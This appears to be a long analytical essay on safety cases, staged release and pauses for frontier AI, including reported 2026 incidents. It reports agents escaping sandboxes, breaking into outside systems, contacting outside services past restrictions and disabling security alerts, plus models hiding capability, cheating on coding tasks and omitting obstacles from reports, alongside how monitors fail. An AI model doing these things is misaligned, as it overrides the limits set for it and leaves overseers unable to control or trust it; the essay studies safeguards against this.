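The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't rests on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good play is feasible with realistic computing power, and evidence that the agent did not hold back in training | No reliable way to show that it did not hold back |
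| 2. An agent that debates this well is rarely wrong | A proof that debate leads to the right answers, and trials of how well people judge | Errors that most human judges share |
| 3. Its error rate stays below a limit during use | Continued training on its real work, set up correctly | Works only where the first errors do little harm |
| 4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | Slow sabotage, and an agent that becomes more capable during use |

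The first claim fails if the agent practises *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding a strategy in training so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater still does about as well as before, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new ways of examining a model's internal activity, and they call the lack of good evidence here a major gap. More than a year later, OpenAI had trouble catching Astra's deliberate wrong answers, which suggests that holding back is still hard to detect.

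Developers can't support the second claim by checking the agent's answers, because debate is meant for questions that people can't check. The sketch instead compares debate with an imaginary procedure in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. This would take far too long, but strong debaters should be able to predict how it would end and argue only the part that decides it. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about who is better, even though it follows only one of many possible sequences of moves.

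Even the imaginary procedure could give wrong answers. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who each see only one part would not notice. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases would not. The developer could measure these biases in mathematics, where it knows the answers, but they may be worse in other subjects. The result must also be *stable*, meaning that a small change in the probabilities given to the debaters' claims doesn't reverse it. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence of stability yet and left that box in their diagram empty. In the form of debate they prefer, an unstable question produces no answer, so the system is safe but not useful for that question.

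The third claim deals with changes between training and use. While the agent is in use, the developer keeps holding debates about its answers and actions and regularly retrains it on the results. The developer also holds several debates about each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If the agent starts making a new kind of mistake that debate can detect, retraining should correct it.

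### Why the setting must tolerate errors

Retraining corrects an error only after it has happened. If $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, and the agent makes $k$ decisions between rounds of retraining, then the developer could lose up to

$$\rho k$$

before it corrects the problem. With decisions that cost at most \$10 each and retraining after every 1,000, the loss is at most \$10,000. If one decision could destroy records worth \$10 million, the developer would learn of the mistake too late. Buhl and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake.

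The fourth claim is that the data centre is such a setting. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the debates will miss, so they assume that each one does as much damage as a hostile agent could arrange. The agent must then be unable to make enough errors in one run to cause a disaster.

Suppose it takes 2,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, independently of each other, so that a run contains two bad actions on average. The chance of successful sabotage depends heavily on how many bad actions it takes:

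| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Chance that a run contains enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |

An error rate of 0.1% can therefore be easily low enough in one setting and far too high in another. The resets also matter a great deal, because an agent that could combine its bad actions from ten runs would have 20 on average, and its chance of reaching ten would be over 99%.

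The calculation also fails if the bad actions come in groups. An agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took ten bad actions in the fifth would have the same average error rate, but it could commit sabotage in a fifth of its runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the agent might coordinate across runs without communicating, because they come from the same model. A paper could also subtly mislead without making a false statement. Because the agent keeps learning, it might find ways to do the same damage with fewer actions.

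In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining could come too late to prevent harm. The developer would need good evidence that the agent was not just behaving well until it had a chance to do harm. One idea is to debate each action before the agent takes it, but Buhl and colleagues think this would only partly solve the problem.

They conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques", so a developer could not have used it in 2025 to approve a real agent. It is more useful as a list of what to find out. It also shows that the first two claims, which concern the technique itself, would not be enough even with perfect evidence, because the developer also has to show that the proposed setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

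### A short case for the coding agent

The company that wants its coding agent to work unattended for two days has an easier problem, because its engineers can check most of the results and the agent is no better at the work than they are. But the agent's setting is riskier than the data centre in the debate sketch, because the agent works four times as long, has a network connection, and might change something outside the company.

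Suppose the company limits the network to a few approved sites and adds a monitor that can pause the run. Its main claim might be: "In unattended runs of up to 48 hours on this company's code, the agent does harm that nobody can undo in fewer than 1 run in 1,000." The setting includes the current model version, the list of sites, the monitor and the company's own engineers as users. Four smaller claims support the main one:

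| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can't reach customer data or live systems | A full list of its permissions, and repeated attempts by security staff to get past its limits | An approved site might give it a way to reach others |
| 2. It attempts irreversible harm in at most 5% of runs | 60 full-length test runs without an attempt | The test work may be easier than the real work |
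| **3. The monitor stops at least 99% of such attempts (weakest claim)** | 300 varied planted failures, all caught | Real failures may be of kinds that nobody planted |
| 4. Engineers can undo the other mistakes | A rehearsal in which they restored the code and reversed changes on the approved sites | Engineers may miss an error when they review two days of work |

The first claim is an argument from inability, the second from trust, and the last two from safeguards. Multiplying the limits in the second and third claims gives

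$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005,$$

or 1 run in 2,000, which is within the company's limit. The result holds with at least 90% confidence if the tests resemble real use.

The monitor makes the safety case practical by reducing the testing it requires. Sixty two-day runs take 120 days of running time, or four days with 30 copies of the agent. The company would need about 3,000 clean runs, or more than 16 years of running time, to support the same limit by testing the agent alone.

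The case therefore depends most on the claim about the monitor, which is also the weakest. The 300 planted failures represent only the kinds of failure that the testers thought of. If the monitor missed 20% of the agent's real attempts instead of 1%, the calculation would support a limit of only 1 run in 100, ten times the company's standard. This is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that its tests had not captured. Planted failures are also often single bad actions, while a two-day run gives the agent time to do damage through many steps that each look harmless.

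The company could strengthen the claim by having a separate team plant failures that develop over a whole run, without telling the people who built the monitor what to expect. It could also, as in the debate sketch, reset the agent every 12 hours and carry only reviewed code over to the next run. The engineers would have to review the work four times instead of once, but each review would be smaller and the agent would have less time to build on an early mistake.

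The company should also write down which changes would mean the case no longer holds. A new model version would remove the support for the second and third claims, and perhaps the first. If the company added a site to the approved list, it would have to re-examine the first and fourth claims.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published its own guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

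The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how the company runs its training, and investigations after something goes wrong. On the technical side, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review the training tasks, both by hand and with AI agents, so that the model isn't rewarded for cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises tests and set the levels of recognition that block the training run. The automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning.

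After analysing whether it is safe to do so, the developer should also have models from its own frontier training runs attack the sandbox and every service that a model could access. It should monitor runs live and store the records where nobody can alter them. A run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by IT之家. The developer should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to grade or train another model, so that it can remove the effects.

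Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. IT之家 lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this.

Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than deciding by majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one of them would spot it 97% of the time, and a majority would do so 78% of the time. But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws. Individual vetoes also stop more runs that would have been safe. This seems acceptable when the alternative is a model that escapes its sandbox, as long as the reviewers don't become reluctant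 to use a veto that sets the company back by weeks.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi proposes extending vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run doesn't sit at one level of management. He also wants developers to count an incident whenever a model intends or tries to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it. This would make the evidence in a safety case more informative, because a developer that counts only successful misbehaviour can't tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one contained by a good sandbox, and the difference matters as soon as the model leaves the sandbox.

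The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. A training run that meets all of them could therefore produce a model that is unsafe to connect to a customer's records. The safety case for training covers a setting with a sandbox and live monitoring, and a customer may have neither. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage of use. These steps close part of the gap, provided that each review examines the new setting rather than simply repeating the last review's conclusion.

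### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's reviews

Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents for such models. The three companies now differ in when they require the document and what it has to conclude.

A safety case has to argue that the risk is low enough, whereas Anthropic's risk reports estimate how much risk remains. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly and after large gains in capability. Their writers can be candid more easily because they don't have to reach a particular conclusion. But the reports are also less useful as a safeguard, since Anthropic can publish bad news and go ahead anyway.

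Google DeepMind's safety case reviews come closer to the traditional method. In 2025 the company said it carried out these reviews before an external launch, once a model had reached a relevant capability level. It described them as detailed analyses showing how the risks had been reduced to a manageable level. It was extending them to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Each review has to reach a conclusion about a specific launch. However, a review starts only when a model reaches the relevant capability level, so a developer that underestimates a model's capabilities may never begin one.

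OpenAI's guidelines apply earliest, while a model is still in training, and they name people who can stop the run. Use most often goes beyond what was tested when a business gives an unchanged model new tools or new work, and none of the three processes clearly covers this. The developer has no launch to review, so the business would have to make its own safety case, and it may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

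### Writing the case to fit the decision

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to deploy the system. They may decide first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. Engineers in older industries call the result *paper safety*, a document that exists to approve a decision and has no effect on the system. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases for AI risk becoming paper safety because they mostly try to justify a finished model just before its release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its designers reduced the dangers at every stage, and tests such as firing birds into the engine are only part of the evidence. A developer that only tests a finished model and finds no problems has much less evidence that it is safe.

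Feakins and colleagues propose starting the safety case when development starts and keeping it up to date until the system is retired. The developer would list the possible hazards, record what it did about each, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. Hazards found early could still lead to changes in the design or the training data, when changes are easier to make. By this standard, OpenAI's guidelines are an improvement because they begin during training. But the guidelines cover only that stage, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, since a decision in one stage can create a hazard in another.

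Another remedy is to have someone argue the opposite side. OpenAI's guidelines include dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that the run has gone badly wrong and explain how it happened. Some AI researchers have proposed a full "risk case" against the system, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because industry authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a reason to be careful with the format, but someone should still have the job of finding the flaws.

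Outsiders can also test the claims. Apollo, which has no product to release, will examine the questions about training and monitoring at OpenAI. It will also assess two claims that Zvi quotes: that strong tests don't lead models to subvert their developers, and that models haven't attempted this during internal use. Together the four claims form much of an argument from trust. However, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

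Tying managers' performance reviews to safety could also help, but managers would have a reason to classify serious incidents as minor if those incidents counted against them. Someone outside the team should therefore decide how severe each incident was.

### Whether the method suits AI

Safety cases were developed for machines, such as reactors, whose designers understand how they work and have seen many of the ways they fail. Language models change more often than reactors do, behave differently when a request is reworded, and sometimes fail in ways nobody has seen before. A case that breaks a claim into a list of known hazards may look complete but omit the most important one. Zvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, under which developers would give a complete account of the remaining risks. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement, but that even following all of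 them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Feakins and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with systems as complex and unpredictable as frontier models. One such method, multiplying the failure rates of separate parts as in the coding agent's case, can mislead when a model and its monitor share blind spots. They also point out that standard risk assessment breaks down if even a tiny chance of human extinction counts as an infinite loss, since no benefit could then justify any deployment.

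But they draw the opposite conclusion about the method as a whole. They argue that AI developers have borrowed its name and diagrams but left out much of the discipline, such as tracking hazards over a system's whole life. They see frequent change as a reason to keep revising the case, which older industries already expect. Developers should add an unfamiliar kind of failure to the list of hazards as soon as anyone sees it, then check which existing claims assumed it wouldn't happen.

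This reply is convincing for failures that come with some warning, but it helps less if the first failure is catastrophic. The developer then has to rely on limits that hold whatever the model tries to do, such as the offline data centre in the debate sketch, and accept a less useful system.

### Whether companies can finish in time

The most discouraging objection is that companies may be unable to make a strong case for very capable systems before they want to use them. Suppose that a company's tests leave a 5% chance that a new model is scheming, that a scheming model without safeguards would cause a disaster, and that the company accepts a risk of 0.1%. Its safeguards would have to prevent 98% of the disasters:

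$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.98) = 0.001.$$

The company would also have to show this for a model that may be better at finding weaknesses than the people testing the safeguards. It might believe the model is probably safe and still not be able to show the risk is below 0.1%. It would also need security good enough to stop governments from stealing the model, because a thief could run it without the safeguards. Each of these problems could take years to solve, and a company that waited would fall behind competitors that did not.

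OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a company will accept a delay when its tests go badly. But OpenAI already had a successful model on the market and hoped to reuse the same base model for later ones. Giving up one release is a much smaller loss than stopping for years because a safety case is incomplete.

If a company will go ahead whether or not it can make the case, requiring a safety case to conclude that the system is "safe enough" puts pressure on its writers to stretch the evidence. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An honest estimate of a high risk would be more useful to governments and the public than a weak argument that the risk is low. Anthropic's format may therefore work better than a traditional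 safety case for systems of this kind, provided the company publishes the estimate before it acts.

The objection is much weaker for ordinary extensions of use. The company with the coding agent can run its 60 tests in a few days, and if they go badly, it can keep the sessions at 30 minutes and lose little. Developers can also make a strong case for a powerful system in a narrow setting long before they can make one for general release. Buhl and colleagues hope that closely contained systems could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. The developer would then have to avoid treating the case for the contained system as covering the same system outside containment.

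## Releasing in stages, pausing and withdrawing

A safety case covers a system in one setting, but developers usually want to use the system in several, with more users and more access each time. In a *staged release*, the developer widens access step by step, checks the system between steps and remains able to go back. A *gate* is a check that the model must pass before the next stage. Even after a model passes a gate, developers need to be able to stop or go back by pausing a training run, returning the model to an earlier stage or withdrawing it from customers.

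### Stages and gates

A very capable model typically goes through four stages. The table lists suggested conditions for starting each stage and for halting it.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and with what access | Evidence that should open the gate | Signs that should close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed research | Researchers, in a closed environment | Determined attacks on the sandbox that all fail, and a tested way to stop every run | Any contact with the outside, or an alert that nobody answers in time |
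| Internal use | The developer's staff, with code, messages and other company systems | Alignment tests with a pass mark set in advance, and a monitor tested on planted failures | Attempts to get round restrictions, or failures that the monitor missed |
| Limited outside access | Chosen testers and customers | A good record in internal use, and attacks on the safeguards against misuse | Misuse that gets past the safeguards, or tasks unlike any tested |
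| General access | Anyone | Enough tasks of each kind during limited access to support the chosen limit | A failure rate above the limit, or a new kind of serious failure |

A good record at one stage limits how badly the next can go, but only loosely. If a model completes $n$ tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about $3/n$. If the next stage involves $g$ times as many tasks, the developer should be prepared for up to

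$$\frac{3}{n} \times gn = 3g$$

serious failures. Suppose staff use a model for 30,000 tasks and see none. If the developer then gives it to testers who bring 300,000 tasks, it could see up to 30. If it goes straight to the public and 30 million tasks, it could see up to 3,000. With smaller steps, the developer can stop after the first few failures. But even a stage with no more tasks than the last could bring three, so a clean record alone can't justify a stage in which one failure would be a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are similar at both stages, which they often aren't.

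A developer can reverse a release only if it still controls the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch customers back to the previous version, as long as it has kept that version working. If it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### OpenAI's stages and Anthropic's restricted release

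OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. During research, OpenAI's most advanced models now train without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company has teams of its strongest models continuously attack these barriers by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

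When OpenAI deploys a model internally, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This access lets the model do more damage, for example by sending confidential data to the wrong place. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools.

Since November, the company has also had a central switch for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the switch breaks down, which is sensible because a model can't escape control by disabling the switch.

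At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. This wording is as open to interpretation as the overall standard in its framework.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Anthropic's approach doesn't depend on software that can distinguish attackers from legitimate users, since most people can't use the model. However, ordinary customers get no benefit from it, and Anthropic learns little about how the model would behave if they used it. OpenAI's approach avoids both problems, but it fails if users can get round the restrictions.

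### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and later had METR and Redwood Research assess the agents' behaviour.

The break-in happened at the research stage, before the model's release. Staged release is based on the assumption that this stage is the safest, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The agents in the laboratory therefore had weaker protections than a customer's agents would have had. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment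 and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run with tools.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could resume.

A second problem arose on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

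On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, although it had already suspended internal use of its long-running model.

OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them and extend its monitoring. Its new requirements included:

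- stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model
- network controls designed so that one compromised system would not be enough to reach the internet
- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- a rule that staff should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest priority is false

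The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI first trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Starting small was a good use of the pause because it produced evidence about the training process while limiting the damage from a failure. However, OpenAI didn't publish the results it had required from these smaller runs, so outsiders can't judge how strict the requirements were.

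OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents took more than 30 further hours to break into Hugging Face. The margin is large, but OpenAI built the monitoring after learning what the agents had done. A prompt alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it, and that step went wrong in September.

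### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, based on automated tests and work with experts. In the experts' assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that OpenAI had added what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before it used Astra internally. "Blocking" means that staff can't use a model for practical work until it has been through the evaluation.

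Among outside users, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to extend access to other people who defend computer systems. When tested with attempts to talk them into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. Separate classifiers also check for misuse, and the model behaves more strictly for accounts that seem risky.

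A monitor also checks Astra's own actions when it uses tools. If the monitor detects a possible unauthorised action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it can pause the task and ask the user to review the action. For businesses that connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and said it expected to relax them over time. Relaxing a restriction after a cautious launch is easier than imposing one once customers depend on the function. But each relaxation changes the setting that the safety tests covered, so it should have its own gate.

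On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra had carried out attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off in these simulations. In OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face incident, the order was reversed, with Sol going after forbidden targets in more than half of runs and Astra in none.

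OpenAI also ran its test without the cyber safeguards of its public products, so switching off the classifiers doesn't explain the difference. Astra may differ partly because it is better at completing attacks, while Sol may have tried and failed. The two tests also used different tasks, and Astra may have recognised one of them more easily. Whatever the reason, a developer that had relied on OpenAI's result alone would have been too confident that Astra stays within its task.

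AISI's figure shows how much the case for release depends on the classifiers and the monitor. The public version has both, so the figure doesn't estimate how often that version attacks anyone. If OpenAI wanted to remove a safeguard for trusted customers, it would need new evidence for that setting, and the AISI result would be a reason to keep the safeguard until then.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while looking for information that was hard to find offline. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent first tested the chatbot with a simple question and then sent 18 requests for help. The harm seems to have been slight, but the incident undermined OpenAI's safety case, which depended on the model being unable to reach the internet and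 on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded.

The first assumption was wrong. The second was partly wrong, because OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring had rated some of these cases less severely than it should have. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, the monitoring sometimes treated this as a sign that the agent hadn't reached an outside service at all.

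In the incident of 20 September, monitoring flagged the contact after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff shut the run down by hand only about two and a half hours after the alert. The rule that OpenAI announced in August required staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert unless they could show that the alert was false. If this alert had that priority, they would have missed the deadline by about two hours.

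The time a model has to do damage is the sum of the time to detect a problem, the time to decide and the time to stop. If OpenAI had followed its rule in this case and had been able to use Control Room, the total would have been at most about 46 minutes, with 15 minutes to detect the problem, 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop. Control Room shortens only the last step. The decision may well have been the longest part of the delay, and its length depends on whether the people on duty feel able to stop an expensive run before they are certain.

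OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again. Kahn observes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that the improvements made after the Hugging Face incident had not been enough. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

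By then OpenAI had added two independent barriers, either of which should prevent the same kind of access. It also decided not to return the affected model to training, and planned a new run with further alignment measures and tests. This decision was more important because a better barrier would have kept the model away from the internet, but the model might still have looked for another way out.

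### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI later cited it as a model it had held back because more time was needed to meet the company's safety standards.

The company then released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to passages of its system card quoted by Zvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also had to adjust the model's refusals after finding that it was less resistant to jailbreaks. Holding back 6.1 may have kept a worse model away from customers, but the delay did not produce a clearly better one. A release test that compares each model with the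 previous one can't do much more than prevent a decline.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. At both companies, tests had become a way for models to cause harm, so a developer's plans should have to pass a safety check before dangerous evaluations as well as before deployment.

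### Which decisions followed from a rule

OpenAI's framework allowed development to continue after a model reached the Critical level if the safeguards were good enough. Fortune described a broader commitment to pause development once a model reached that level. The table separates what the framework required from what OpenAI chose to do.

| Decision in 2026 | Required by a published rule? | What OpenAI decided for itself |
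|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs after the Hugging Face incident | No, it was a response to an emergency | Which runs to stop and when each could resume |
| Pausing Astra work with weaker controls, 7 August | Largely | To act before it was sure that Astra was Critical |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Partly, for Astra | To include other models, and the length |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Partly, since it was for future versions of Astra | How much evidence was enough |
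| Releasing Astra with limited cyber functions | Safeguards were required | Which limits to use, and that they were sufficient |
| Pausing tool use and training in September | No capability threshold applied, but the safety case had failed | To extend the pause to all of its most capable models |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No specific pass mark | That the alignment results were too poor |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributes the 7 August slowdown to the framework. The rule was useful because it applied before Astra had done any harm. OpenAI made the other pauses mostly in response to incidents or test results about alignment, for which it had no comparable threshold.

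To the company's credit, several of the discretionary decisions went further than the rules required. But discretionary decisions are harder to predict. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same results, outsiders would have had no agreed limit to cite, and they might never have learned of the results. A company under more financial pressure could make the opposite choice without breaking a published rule.

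### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle some of these decisions before a product changes. A company that sells AI-based medical software normally needs a new review for a significant change, such as retraining that affects how well the software works. This discourages improvements, so the FDA lets the company submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies for approval.

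In the plan, the company first describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan. If a new version fails a test, the company can't release it under the plan. Changes that the plan doesn't cover go through the normal process.

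Suppose a company makes a model that predicts sepsis in adults. Its plan might let the company retrain the model every year on recent records, as long as the new version does at least as well as the old one on fresh data from each of five hospitals. The plan would not let the company sell the model for use in children, because that would change what the model is for.

A company could write a similar plan for its coding agent. It might agree to double the maximum length of unattended runs after 60 runs without an attempt at irreversible harm, up to 48 hours. The plan would fix the tools, the network access and the model version, and a single attempt would send the agent back to the previous length until somebody had found the cause. Starting from 30 minutes, the agent would have to pass at seven lengths, from half an hour to 32 hours. This would take

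$$60 \times (0.5+1+2+4+8+16+32) = 3{,}810 \text{ hours}$$

of running time, or just over five days with 30 copies. The results at one length still don't prove that the next is safe, but each step is a much smaller extrapolation than going from half an hour to two days at once.

With such a plan, the company sets its limits before customers are waiting for the change, and it has to decide in advance what would make it reverse the change. If OpenAI had published such a plan, a rule about unauthorised contact with the internet could have triggered the September pause.

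The FDA's approach works best for a product with one purpose and a measurable result. It is less suited to a new general-purpose model, because the developer can't list everything that will change, and the model might gain an ability the plan doesn't mention. Developers should therefore treat a new model as a new product and use change plans for smaller steps, such as a longer run, another tool or a new group of users. A plan also needs people who will carry it out under pressure, as the delay in September showed, so developers should rehearse stopping and returning to the old version.

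### Learning by release

Some failures appear only when people use a system for real work. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include alerts from a security monitor and switched them off. A tester might never have thought of this case, but after seeing it in use, OpenAI could study how its models interpret such instructions. This is the main argument for *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases a system early, learns from its failures and improves the next version. A second argument is that people who defend computer systems need access to powerful models before attackers get them.

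Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, argues for trial and error in alignment more generally. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will work. He proposes that developers use many different checks, like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, including tests of behaviour, examination of the model's internal activity and monitoring after release. If a check reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training and tries again. It deploys the model only once the warning signs have stopped.

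Bowman believes that half a dozen good checks would be enough for AI systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. To pass them, a dangerous model would have to keep its intentions from showing in its reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from tests. As an early example, he cites Claude 3.7. Anthropic found that partly trained versions of the model cheated on coding tasks, and reduced the cheating by adjusting the training.

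The essay also explains how the method could fail. Each time developers change a model until it passes, they may be selecting for models that evade the checks. The danger depends partly on how often training produces an aligned model in the first place. Write $a$ for the chance that one attempt does so and $c$ for the share of misaligned models that the checks catch. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

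$$\frac{(1-a)(1-c)}{a+(1-a)(1-c)}.$$

Suppose the checks catch 95% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If only a tenth of attempts produce one, that chance rises to 31%. Six failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time if half of attempts produce an aligned model, and 39% of the time if a tenth do, so they are strong evidence that aligned models are rare. A developer that has failed many times in a row should therefore trust its first success less.

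Better checks help a great deal. Six independent checks that each catch only 60% of misaligned models would together catch 99.6%, reducing the figure of 31% to about 4%. But the checks may share weaknesses, and the calculation assumes that models don't get better at evading them. Bowman suggests testing the whole set by having researchers who know every check build a deliberately misaligned model that tries to get past them. If the model gets past, the developer needs better checks, but catching it is only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in many other ways.

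The usual objection to learning by release is that it works only when failures are visible, small and reversible. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that developers can't assume failures will be visible. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. A four-week trial to decide whether to give such agents more access would have ended before OpenAI discovered a failure like this. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that got round their security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and it expects the search for further cases to take months.

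Even a visible failure may do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. The Hugging Face incident taught OpenAI a lot, but the break-in was at another company, which had not agreed to take that risk. With a more capable model or a more important target, the first failure could be a disaster. Some smaller failures, such as a leak of confidential data, also can't be undone.

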